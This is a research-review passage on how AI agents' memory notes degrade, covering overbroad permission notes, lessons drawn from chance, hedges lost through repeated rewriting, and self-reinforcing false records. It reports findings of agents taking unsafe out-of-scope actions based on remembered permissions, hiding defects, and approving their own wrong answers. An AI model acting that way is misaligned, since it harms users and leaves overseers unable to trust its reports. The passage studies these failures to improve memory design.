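Some of the harm arises when the agent reads its memory, so it would occur even if notes were perfectly accurate. Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 34% of everyday tasks when it had only the transcript of the original conversation. Transcripts were especially harmful in batch tasks, where the agent applied a list of decisions marked as reviewed, one of which was wrong. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in about 83% of these tasks with either a transcript or a note.

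There is only weak evidence that the extra harm from notes comes from their broader wording. Notes in the three narrower levels of the scale led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest notes. GPT-5.6 wrote much narrower notes than the Claude models, and only 15% of its permission notes stated a standing rule. Its notes still raised the rate of unsafe actions in every comparison, and its rate of hiding defects rose from 36% to 96%.

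A short note may have more influence than a transcript because it isolates one preference and presents it at the start of the session, while a transcript surrounds the same preference with details of the chore. The experiments didn't test this explanation, but they do show that removing the sweeping notes would leave much of the problem in place.

The researchers designed every high-stakes task to fall outside the scope of the memory, and the software loaded each note automatically. The results therefore show how badly a note can mislead an agent, not how often this happens in ordinary use.

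### Lessons drawn from chance

An agent can also write a rule based on an event that had no general cause. In *Lessons from Luck*, a model read about a scripted run that used one of two tools, then wrote a lesson for future runs. A fresh session of the same model received the lesson, the result of that run and a log of both tools' past performance, and picked a tool for the next run. In one sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, so there was no good reason to switch.

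After the better tool failed by chance, models that had the lesson from that failure picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time. Models that had an irrelevant note instead picked it 0.4% of the time. Both groups had the same evidence, so the lesson caused the difference.

The models varied widely around this average. Qwen 3.8 Max picked the worse tool 39% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Opus 5.5 wrote that "one failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the better tool. The effect was also much larger (18 percentage points compared with 4) when the log didn't specify whether failures were independent. In those cases a model could reasonably suspect that the tool was still broken, so not every switch was a clear mistake.

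Some errors came from ignoring a lesson's condition. In one example, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if a backup tool failed, the agent should try the other tool "in the same run". In the next session, the agent used this advice to choose its first tool for a new run. This is a read-time error in the terms of *The Memory Trap*, because the written lesson still had its limit.

Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models picked it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. This result may not apply to the web-shop agent, whose third attempt succeeded after it raised the time limit, perhaps by coincidence. The models in the experiment could compare the lucky run with hundreds of earlier ones, while the agent's next session would have only the note.

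### From other people's words to the agent's own guesses

The experiments show agents recording users' one-off requests as standing rules and users' tentative remarks as facts. None started with an agent's own tentative explanation, such as the suspicion about the vendor, and measured how often the stored note kept the hedge. The claim that agents treat their own guesses the same way is an extrapolation.

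It is plausible because the same model writes both kinds of note, under the same pressure to be brief. The test-repair experiment comes closer to the agent's own reasoning, because nobody told the agent to change the tests and it worked out the procedure itself. However, it had seen the same fault ten times by then, so a general rule was reasonable, and the mistake was to apply it to a different fault. In *Lessons from Luck*, one event was enough to produce a general lesson, but the writing instructions asked for lessons that would apply to future tasks.

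An agent might also record its own uncertainty more carefully than a user's. It has just done the work and knows what it didn't check, but when a user mentions Alice's promotion in passing, it has little reason to note how sure the user was. Opus 5.5's lesson about expected variance shows that a model can record the weakness of its own evidence.

### Writing notes that keep their limits

A general instruction to be accurate does not reliably work. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of an overly broad summary nearly doubled, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Panthi and colleagues told models to preserve tense and aspect, the verb forms that show whether a situation is ongoing. Two of the models they tested stopped losing this information, but two others lost more of it.

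More specific instructions worked better. When Kwon told the extraction model to keep a speaker's hedges and sources, wrong approvals fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on confident statements. In *Lessons from Luck*, telling the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand reduced choices of the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction for successes and failures, and letting the writer say that nothing needed to change, reduced them to 3.1%. Neither instruction worked for Mistral Large 4, and the study didn't test whether they would also stop an agent from learning that a tool had really broken.

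The format of a note can also help preserve its source and uncertainty. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon wrote 60 claims in two ways, with the source and certainty either in brackets or in labelled fields, and had a model compress them along with other notes. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the uncertainty or source survived in 30% of the labelled claims and 14% of the bracketed ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it survived in 56% and 41%. A repeat with 60 new claims on Haiku 4.5 gave almost the same difference. Longer wording alone didn't help. The labelled fields helped when space was very tight, such as eight notes in 25 words, but worked poorly for claims whose sources disagreed.

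*The Memory Trap* proposes two remedies but tested neither. One is to train models to record the task, the occasion and the person who gave permission. The other is to have the software ask the user before an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. Narrowly worded notes also caused harm in the paper's experiments, so either remedy would need a test of what agents do with the notes.

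Labelled fields need that test too. They help keep a qualifier in the note, but a later agent may ignore it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, adding an "unverified" tag to a confident record reduced wrong approvals only from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. Hedges worked better when they were part of the claim. The web-shop agent's safest entry would probably combine the two, with "the vendor's API may be unreliable" as the claim and separate fields for the log, the date and the missing check.

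## What repeated rewriting does to a note

The web-shop agent's note about the payment vendor could sit unchanged in its file for months, but many memory systems rewrite their notes. They merge new entries into old ones, shorten the result and save it over the previous version, so the model writes each version from the one before. A series of rewrites like this is called a transmission chain. Psychologists studied such chains in people long before language models existed.

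### Stories passed from person to person

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett used a method called serial reproduction, in which one person reads a story and later writes it down from memory, the next person reads only that version, and so on. In *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), a chapter of a book first published in 1932, he described how stories and designs that circulate in a group eventually reach a "thoroughly conventionalised form", which differs between groups.

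*Bartlett revisited* (2014) used lists of words to compare this method with having one person recall the same material several times. The number of correct words stayed constant when one person kept recalling a list, but fell markedly when the list passed between people. Related words that had never been on the list appeared at a steady rate in both conditions, so they made up a growing share of what the chain passed on. An agent that rewrites its notes is closer to the chain of people because, although the same model does all the rewriting, each new session has no information about the original events except the text it receives.

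Some material survives better than the rest. In *The serial reproduction of an urban myth*, the well-known tale of a vanishing hitchhiker survived five reproductions better than "The War of the Ghosts", the unfamiliar folk tale Bartlett used. People also recalled stories better for a strict audience than for a lenient one. Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that Bartlett never held that remembering is always inaccurate, though later psychologists often credit him with that view.

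### Why a chain moves towards the prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied how languages change by working out where a chain of learners ends up if they all reason well. Each learner hears some sentences, infers a language from them, and produces new sentences for the next learner. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before any data arrive, and updates it using Bayes' rule. The prior covers anything that makes one conclusion easier to reach than another, not just innate beliefs. For a model that rewrites notes, it could include a habit of making unqualified statements.

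The main result depends on five assumptions:

- Each learner sees only what the previous learner produced, and nothing new from the world.
- All learners have the same prior and produce data in the same way.
- Each learner knows how likely every hypothesis is to produce any given data, and applies Bayes' rule correctly.
- Each learner then picks one hypothesis at random according to its updated probabilities. If it considers a hypothesis 70% likely, it picks that hypothesis 70% of the time.
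- Any hypothesis can eventually lead to any other, so the chain can't get stuck.

Under these assumptions, the probability that a learner far along the chain holds a given hypothesis equals that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner saw.

To see why, suppose that at some step the learners' hypotheses already follow the prior, P(h). The data d that they produce then have the distribution

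P(d) = Σₕ P(d|h) P(h)

A learner who sees d picks h with probability P(h|d) = P(d|h) P(h) / P(d). Averaged over everything the learner might see, the probability of picking h is

Σ_d P(h|d) P(d) = Σ_d P(d|h) P(h) = P(h)

The last step works because the probabilities of all possible data under h add up to 1. A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there, and a standard theorem shows that a chain that can't get stuck approaches this one stable distribution from any starting point. Informally, the original evidence enters the chain once, while the prior affects every step.

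In the web-shop example, the chance that the vendor was at fault was 20% before any failure and 43% after the first session. Suppose each later session read the latest note, picked one explanation in this way, and wrote a new note as if that explanation were true. The share of notes blaming the vendor would drift back to 20%, and the evidence from the log would be lost. The opposite happens when an agent counts its note as new evidence at each reading. In the first case, the evidence is lost because each new note leaves out how likely its explanation was. A hedge gives some indication of that likelihood, so it can preserve the evidence if it survives rewriting.

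A slight bias in the prior has a larger effect if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish give formulas for two languages that let us calculate the difference. Suppose the languages agree about half of all objects, speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, and the prior gives the first language a 60% chance. If learners pick at random in proportion to probability, 60% of them speak the first language in the long run. If they always choose the more probable language, about 95% do, because they choose the first whenever the data fit both equally well. A model set to choose its most probable next token at every step loosely resembles the second kind of learner, so a mild tendency could come to dominate its notes.

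Experiments with people support the general prediction. Kalish (2007) confirmed it with chains of people who learned mathematical functions from one another. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which people learned a small artificial language with some unpredictable variation. Each learner had only a weak bias against the variation, but the variation gradually disappeared as the language passed from learner to learner.

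### A hypothetical example with two states

The same mathematics can be applied to a hedge. Suppose a note is either hedged ("the vendor's API may be unreliable") or firm ("the vendor's API is unreliable"). As purely hypothetical numbers, let each rewrite make a hedged note firm with probability 0.30 and a firm note hedged with probability 0.05. If fₙ is the probability that the note is firm after n rewrites, then

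fₙ₊₁ = 0.30 × (1 − fₙ) + 0.95 × fₙ = 0.30 + 0.65 × fₙ

| Rewrites | Chance the note is firm, if it began hedged | Chance the note is firm, if it began firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 30% | 95% |
| 2 | 50% | 92% |
| 3 | 62% | 90% |
| 5 | 76% | 87% |
| 10 | 85% | 86% |
| Long run | 86% | 86% |

The long-run figure is the value of f that another rewrite leaves unchanged, 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05). After five rewrites, the wording of the first note already makes little difference.

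The long-run share of firm notes depends only on the ratio of the two rates, while the speed of the change depends on their sum. With rates ten times lower, 0.03 and 0.005, a model would have made only 14% of hedged notes firm after five rewrites, but the share would still eventually reach 86%. If a model never restores a hedge, every note eventually becomes firm. Panthi and colleagues found this kind of one-way loss when models turned temporary states into permanent ones. A rewriter that sees only the firm note has little reason to restore a hedge, so doing so probably requires going back to the log.

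The example assumes that the rates stay the same however often the model has rewritten the note. In real chains they may not.

### Chains of model-written text

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, gave six models 20 texts written by people and ran chains of 50 steps, in which each step saw only the previous text. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. The researchers tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, looking for attractors, which are states that a repeated process tends towards from many starting points. For each property they fitted a straight line:

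final value = I + s × initial value

Differences between the starting texts survive in full if s is 1 and disappear if s is 0. The strength of the attractor is 1 − s, and its position is I / (1 − s), the value the chain would leave unchanged. For the hypothetical note after five rewrites, I is 0.76 and s is 0.12, so the attractor is at 0.86 and has a strength of 0.88.

Looser instructions produced stronger attractors, with the weakest pull for rephrasing and the strongest for continuing a text. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero, while positivity mostly survived rephrasing. Some models made texts shorter and others made them longer. The results of a single step often predicted later results poorly. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's first texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic. One weakness of the straight-line method is that it gives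 each attractor a single position. The positivity of texts from two Llama models split into two groups, and a position between the groups might describe few real texts.

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), Geng, Mohamed and colleagues had models repeatedly rephrase sentences or translate them into another language and back. Some chains of rewrites ended up cycling through a few sentences, while others were still producing new ones when the experiment stopped. Rewriting could increase or reduce variety, depending on the first sentence and on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) summarises work in which the damage from repeated translation depended on the length of the chain and the languages it passed through.

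Some loops lose almost everything about their starting point. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model draw a picture from a description and another describe the picture, 100 times over. One chain began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and ended with a luxurious red room. The 700 chains ended in about a dozen generic themes, such as stormy lighthouses and grand interiors. Raising the temperature made the steps more varied but didn't prevent this convergence. These loops lose far more at each step than a model does when it rewrites a note, because a picture can't carry most of what a sentence contains.

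The newest and most reassuring of these results comes from *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each, with instructions to preserve every claim and number. At temperature 0, the first revision changed about 6% of the text, and every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 revisions on average. At the default temperature, small changes continued for longer. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared versions of ten of the abstracts, preferred the final one every time and judged that all ten had kept their meaning.

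So repeated rewriting doesn't always distort a text, but the evidence that these abstracts kept their meaning is fairly thin. It comes from one model's judgment of ten texts, and models tend to rate model-written prose highly. The model also rated technical fidelity in general, so it might have overlooked a missing "may".

The abstracts also didn't all become the same text. Each had reached what Griffiths and Kalish call a sink, a state that the chain enters and never leaves. Their theorem doesn't cover chains with sinks, and when there are several sinks, where a chain ends depends on where it starts. A capable model with strict instructions may therefore either drop a hedge in the first two or three rewrites or keep it indefinitely. The steady 30% risk in the two-state example would then be too high for later rewrites.

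### Consolidating a store of lessons

Wu and colleagues had the model rephrase text without giving it any new information to add. An agent's memory usually grows, and the software asks the model to consolidate it by combining new experience with existing notes into general lessons. Consolidating is harder than rephrasing because the model must decide which experiences belong together and how broadly each lesson applies.

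Zhang and colleagues used this kind of loop when they saw GPT-5.4's accuracy on familiar puzzles fall to about 54%. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI, a test in which a solver works out a rule from a few example grids. The model updated its lessons after each puzzle for ten rounds. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the store. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the damage came from the way the model updated its lessons.

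On a broader set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy over ten runs was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten rounds. Zhang and colleagues also count how many puzzles the model solved at least once in the ten runs, which fell from 33 to 20. That comparison is less fair because they chose puzzles the model could solve without memory. The fall in average accuracy between the first round and the tenth doesn't have this problem.

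Newer models showed the same pattern. In another test, a coding agent could inspect, revise or delete anything in its memory. The table shows the agent's accuracy with four models.

| Model | No memory | Highest point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Memory helped all four models at first, and at the end Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its memory than without it. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points, so a longer context doesn't explain the later decline. An automatic search for better prompts recovered only part of the loss, using instructions to distrust the memory.

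Zhang and colleagues then restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or do during an update, while keeping the puzzles and their order the same:

| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, but didn't rewrite any | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
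| Kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Banning rewriting gained about 7 points, and hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20. This suggests that seeing old lessons did more damage than rewriting, which they call the most damaging single step. The model wrote worse new lessons when it could see its old ones, which is self-conditioning at the moment of writing. Deleting lessons also helped. In WebShop, a single stored procedure had led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something, and removing that procedure raised the agent's success rate.

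Raw logs of past runs did best in this comparison, though not everywhere. On ALFWorld's household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory, 90% with logs and between 58% and 85% with four sets of distilled lessons. But on a set of everyday app tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with distilled lessons, at 74%, compared with at most 70% with logs. Logs also keep growing, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need to condense them. They recommend keeping the logs as evidence and condensing them selectively instead of after every task.

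### Errors that outlast contrary evidence

Each session gives an agent new observations, so its notes don't depend only on earlier notes. These observations should correct mistakes. In theory, they also change what the notes eventually contain, because when learners in a chain also see the world for themselves, the end result depends on the world as well as on their prior.

In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined whether such corrections happen in an agent that rewrites a short summary of its progress after every action, using the previous summary, the action and what it now observes. They call it "self-consistency bias" when wrong claims in the previous summary persist in the new one. To detect it, they follow a single claim through successive summaries, compare it with the recorded state of the environment, and classify it at each step as correct, contradicted, too vague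 to judge or absent.

In one run, the summary placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as holding an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. Its next summary had the right room but still described the pot as holding the unknown substance. The false claim about the pot remained through several more observations of an empty pot, then became vague and finally disappeared. No summary described the pot as empty. The agent's location was also wrong again in a later summary.

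Counting errors in the final summary would have missed most of this, since a claim that dropped out looks the same as one the agent corrected. But Choi and colleagues selected this run after the fact, and it came from a small model with 3 billion weights. It shows that a false claim can outlast direct evidence against it, but not how often this happens. They also compared training methods, two of which raised the agent's task scores, but didn't test whether those methods reduced inherited errors. All the rewriting also took place within one task. Across sessions, the web-shop agent would see contrary evidence much less often, perhaps only when it called the vendor's API again.

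### Familiar and unusual commitments

If rewriting moves a note towards what the model already tends to write, the effect depends on how ordinary the note is. "Payment APIs can be unreliable, so retry with a longer time limit" is standard advice that a model could produce without any memory. Rewriting should preserve it and may make it firmer. "Ask Dana in finance before changing vendors, because of the dispute last spring" contains details that no model would guess. If a rewrite drops Dana or the dispute, the next model would not produce them on its own. The agent's original suspicion is between these two cases. Its general form is familiar, but the specific vendor and Tuesday are not, so it could easily turn into generic advice about time limits.

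None of the experiments with models directly compared familiar and unusual notes. The hitchhiker story offers some evidence from people, and the fall in toxicity suggests that hostile wording fades when models rewrite it. But the accusation can remain after the hostile tone fades. "The vendor ignored us again" might become "the vendor is unresponsive", which is calmer but makes a broader claim.

Agreement between notes is also weaker evidence than it looks. If ten agents running the same model all end up with a note that the vendor's API is unreliable, they may have started from ten different incidents and arrived at the explanation that model tends to produce. Changing the model may change that explanation, but it can also damage good notes. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 build a memory and the much smaller GPT-5-nano continue updating it, and the memory became less useful to all three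 models they tested with it. An operator who needs an unusual instruction to last would do better to keep it in a file that the software copies word for word and the model never rewrites.

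## How a memory store that feeds itself settles on true or false content

In many memory stores, the agent can add records but never rewrites or deletes them, so a false conclusion can spread when the agent retrieves it, repeats it and stores the repetition. Suppose the web-shop agent has ten records of failed deployments, six of which wrongly blame the payment vendor. After the next failure, it retrieves a few of them, decides on a cause and saves its answer as an eleventh record. Over many failures, the store may fill with the false explanation or with true ones, depending on how often the agent repeats the false one compared with how common it already is in the store.

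### A small case by hand

The store starts with ten records, six of them false (60%). The copy probability is the chance that the next record is false. If it is 0.8, the expected number of false records after one write is 6.8 out of 11, or 62%. If it is 0.6, the same as the starting false share, the expected number is 6.6 out of 11, which is still 60%. A single write always moves the share, up to 7 in 11 (64%) or down to 6 in 11 (55%), but when the copy probability is 0.6 these moves cancel on average.

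An agent that retrieves one record at random and repeats it has a copy probability equal to the false share. This changes if the agent retrieves three records at random and sides with the majority. In a store of ten records, six of them false, 80 of the 120 possible draws include at least two false records, so the copy probability is 67% and the false share tends to rise. With only four false records, the same rule gives 33%, and the share tends to fall. If the agent repeated the falsehood only when all three records agreed on it, the copy probability would be 17% even with six false records, and the false share would tend to fall.

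Some of the ten records repeat others, so siding with the majority is less sensible than it would be if each record came from a separate investigation. Unless the records show which ones are repeats, the agent will count its own old answers as new evidence.

### The copy function

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, ran this loop with real models. They invented a company and a figure for it, such as 68.91 million, and made a false version by changing one digit. The store began with ten records, and either one or nine of them gave the false figure. At each of 150 steps, the software retrieved eight records at random, the model answered a plain question about the figure, and the software added the answer to the store. The prompt included no warning that records might be wrong.

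The copy function γ(φ) is the probability that the model writes a false record when a share φ of the records it has just retrieved are false. If f is the false share of the whole store and n is the number of records, the expected change in f at each write is approximately

df/dt = (γ_eff(f) − f) / n

where γ_eff(f) is the copy function averaged over all the sets of records that the search might return. This is called a mean-field equation because it follows the average and ignores luck. In the hand-worked case, the difference between 0.8 and 0.6, divided by the 11 records after the write, is 0.018, which takes the share from 60% to 62%.

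The equation also gives a threshold for whether a rare falsehood spreads. Suppose a tiny share f of a large store is false. A search for eight records returns one false record with probability about 8f, and almost never returns two, so the model writes a false record with probability about 8f × γ(1/8). The falsehood spreads only if this probability is greater than f, which requires γ(1/8) to be greater than 1/8. For k retrieved records, the threshold is 1/k.

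The table shows copy functions that Chen and colleagues measured over 44 invented figures, in runs that started with nine false records in ten.

| Model | False answers with 1 of 8 records false | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% | 68% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1% | 27% | 59% | 86% | 100% | 70% |
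| Phi-4 | 5% | 21% | 52% | 91% | 100% | 73% |
| Ministral 8B | 3% | 21% | 71% | 86% | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | too few cases | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

To test whether these curves were enough to explain the outcomes, Chen and colleagues replaced each model with a program that wrote false records at the measured rates. For every model, the share of simulated runs that ended mostly false was within nine percentage points of the real share. But when Gemma's curve was measured on only three figures, the simulation gave a share of 9%, compared with the real 68%.

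The low percentages on the left of the table probably overstate how well the models resist a falsehood. A store with nine false records in ten can't return fewer than seven false ones at first, so the data in those cells come only from runs in which the model had already started writing the truth. When Gemma started with one false record in ten, half of its 20 runs still ended mostly false. A copy rate of 3%, far below the threshold of 12.5%, can't produce that result. The copy function therefore probably differs a lot from one figure to another, which a single curve per model hides.

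### Two end states

Of the 220 runs that started with nine false records, 173 ended with more than half of the store false, 39 ended with at most 31% false, and only 8 ended in between. The average final share of false records was 79%, but only 18 runs ended within ten points of it, so the average is a poor guide to what happened in any particular store.

The store can never become entirely false, because the one original true record stays in it. The false share can reach at most 159 of 160 records, or 99.4%, and 28 of Gemma's 44 runs ended at that level. In one of these runs, the first search returned seven false records and one true one, and Gemma wrote the false figure and went on to write it 146 times in 150 steps. In another run, the first search returned the same mix, but Gemma wrote the true figure, repeated it in 148 of the 150 steps and finished with a store that was 7% false.

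These two runs used different invented figures, so their different outcomes were not necessarily due to chance. Across all 220 runs, the choice of figure accounted for 58% of the variation in the final false share, compared with 6% for the choice of model.

The gap between the two groups depends on the copy probability rising with the number of false records. When Chen and colleagues simulated an agent that wrote falsehoods 30% of the time whatever the store contained, 113 of 300 runs ended between the two groups. When the copy probability rises, each false record makes another more likely, as errors within one context do, and the store carries the effect into every later session.

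### Larger models and real facts

Chen and colleagues expected larger models to do better and predicted that fewer than half of their runs would end mostly false. But when nine in ten of the starting records were false, all 20 Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs and 14 of 20 GPT-4o runs ended mostly false, or 85% overall. Much stronger models have since replaced both. A reader who knows nothing about an invented company should believe nine records over one that contradicts them, so the test shows only that greater size didn't help a model find a truth for which it had almost no evidence.

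When records concern real facts, a model can compare them with what it already knows. Chen and colleagues took 36 places and their capitals from Wikidata, a public database, and used another real capital as the false answer for each place. They first asked each model for the capitals with an empty store to measure what it knew. When all eight retrieved records were false, models repeated the false answer 71% of the time for the third of cases they knew least well and 41% for the third they knew best. The rate was 100% in the synthetic test, which used invented figures, so that test overstates the danger even for obscure facts.

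Comparing each run's copy rate with the threshold of 1/8 still correctly indicated whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of the 360 runs that started with one false record in ten. This may be only a small improvement on always guessing a fall, which could have been right in up to about 341 runs, since only about 19 ended mostly false. The copy rates also came from the same runs, so this is more a check on the explanation than a forecast.

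The deployment example is closer to the invented figures than to the capitals, because the model's training contains nothing about that particular failure.

### Four attempts to keep the store true

The first intervention added outside evidence at different times. Judging by the arithmetic, early evidence should have more effect. If a person adds 15 true records to a store of ten, nine of them false, the false share drops to 9 in 25, or 36%, before the agent writes anything. Most of the models in the table would then usually write the truth. If the person waits until the agent has expanded the store to 145 records, still 90% false, the same 15 records lower the false share only to 82%.

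The experiment gave the same order. Without outside evidence, 47% of runs ended mostly false. With 15 true records, the figure was 20% when they came first, 33% when they were spread evenly and 40% when they came last. With 45 true records, it was 7% when they came early and 47% when they came late, the same as with none. Each percentage comes from only 15 runs, but early evidence also did best and late evidence worst in a test with 220 runs per schedule. For the web-shop agent, checking the vendor's status page after the first failure would help much more than checking it after the hundredth record.

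The second intervention was a consistency gate, which saved an answer only if it agreed with the majority of the retrieved records. It worked as intended when the store began mostly true. When the store began mostly false, the gate rejected corrections and saved repeated errors. When the experiment was repeated with new figures, three models that had averaged 73%, 75% and 93% false without the gate all reached about 99.4% with it. The experiment tested only the simplest possible gate. Some deployed systems also weigh other signals, such as how recent or useful a record is.

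In the third, the software replaced one of the eight retrieved records with the model's own previous answer. In a mostly true store, this helped or made no difference in four of the five models, although the result depended heavily on one of the three figures used. In a mostly false store, one model got worse and four showed no clear change. The model's previous answer is another output of the loop, so there was little reason to expect it to correct the other records.

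The fourth intervention marked each record with its origin, so the model could discount what it had written itself. In mostly false stores, this helped only two of the five models. One model's rate of copying falsehoods fell from 80% to 22%, while another's rose from 31% to 58%. The marks helped consistently only when they indicated which records were true. In this loop, authorship is a weak indicator of truth, because the model's own records are true in some runs and false in others.

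### How the search changes the result

All the results so far depend on random retrieval, which few real agents use. In smaller experiments with two models, Chen and colleagues tested a common kind of search that ranks records by similarity of meaning. When one in ten records in the store was false at the start, 3% of runs ended mostly false, compared with 53% under random retrieval. When nine in ten were false at the start, 100% of runs ended mostly false, compared with 93% under random retrieval.

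The similarity search kept returning the same eight records. In one check it did so on 59 consecutive steps, while random retrieval never returned the same set twice in a row. Repeating the same evidence pushed the store further in the direction it had started. A better search engine wouldn't have solved this, because the query contained only the question, which doesn't indicate which of two figures is right.

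A file that loads at every start, such as OpenClaw's MEMORY.md, also shows the agent the same entries each time, so by analogy its early contents may matter a great deal. But in their experiment, Chen and colleagues asked one question 150 times, with one right answer and one planted wrong one, and stored bare answers with no dates, hedges or reasons. Real tasks vary, and many bring new evidence. The researchers don't claim to know how often deployed stores behave like this.

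### Rules that return after deletion

An agent's memory store may hold records of its actions, called trajectories, as well as its conclusions. Chen and colleagues credit *Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) with naming the loop in which an agent writes its own trajectories to memory and then reuses them. These trajectories can bring back a mistake that someone has already deleted.

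Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Suppose the web-shop agent stores the rule "route payments around the vendor" and follows it for a month before an operator deletes it. The deletion doesn't change the logs from that month or any other rules the agent derived from them. When the agent next looks through its logs for lessons, it finds that every successful run avoided the vendor, and it writes the rule again.

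The chance that a single round of lesson-writing adds a bad rule in this way is the product of three probabilities:

q × α × η

where q is the chance that the logs under review include a run influenced by a bad rule, α is the chance that the new lesson is then also bad, and η is the chance that the software stores it. With purely illustrative values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the result is 18%. Deleting the original rule stops it from influencing new runs, but q can stay high for as long as the old logs remain available. A filter on new rules lowers η instead.

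The evidence that this happens in practice is only suggestive. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule as bad if the agent succeeded less often on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it didn't. Rules derived from runs that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves in most of six settings, by up to 55 percentage points. But agents may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, which would make both the old rule and the new one look bad. Wang and colleagues also don't give the number of rules in each group.

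One proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores trajectories and outcomes but no rules. For each task, the agent either reads relevant trajectories directly or derives advice from them and discards it after the task. Tests used three open models on household tasks, online shopping and elementary science experiments. After ten rounds of practice, success on new tasks averaged 59.9% with Anti-Persistence, compared with 53.5% for an agent that stored only trajectories, 49.0% for one that stored only rules and 49.3% for one that stored both.

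Anti-Persistence also learns which kind of advice suits which task, so those averages don't isolate the effect of discarding rules. A more direct comparison kept the method the same and either discarded the advice or stored it:

| Model and task | Success with advice discarded | Success with advice stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
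| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing the advice hurt performance in all four cases, though much less for Qwen on household tasks. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that raw logs preserved GPT-5.4's accuracy better than repeatedly updated lessons did. But a stored rule can also do harm directly by coming up in tasks it doesn't fit, so the drop in performance doesn't establish that stored errors led to new ones. In one test, GPT-5.5 vetted new rules before Wang and colleagues added them to Anti-Persistence as a fixed set. Success in shopping still fell from 56% to 44%, even though a fixed set can't generate new rules.

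Stored rules can help when they are correct. On 30 everyday app tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without any rules, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. Discarding all rules loses the benefit of correct ones. Errors can also still enter memory, because temporary advice shapes the trajectory that the agent stores.

### Memories that the agent grades itself

Many agents grade each record by whether the attempt succeeded. In ordinary use nobody supplies the right answer, so the agent grades its own work. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) measured how often models approved their own wrong answers to factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 31% of the time, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%.

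They then ran an agent on 1,534 questions that required it to write database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past attempts with their grades, wrote a query, graded it, and stored the result. It never deleted anything. It passed 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its right ones. The agent failed on 32% of questions when none of the four retrieved attempts was a wrong query it had passed, and on 61% when all four were.

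Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle calls agents' use of past records "experience-following". The rise from 32% to 61% is what one would expect if agents follow the experience they retrieve, even when it is bad. Hard questions might also tend to have bad entries near them in memory, which would produce the same pattern. Asadolahi and colleagues checked for this by grouping the questions into three levels of difficulty. The relationship held at each level, but differences in difficulty within a level could still explain part of it.

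They use these numbers to predict where the store will settle. Let p be the share of approved records that are in fact wrong, and e the agent's error rate. Then

e = 0.32 + 0.38p

new p = 0.76e / (0.76e + 0.90(1 − e))

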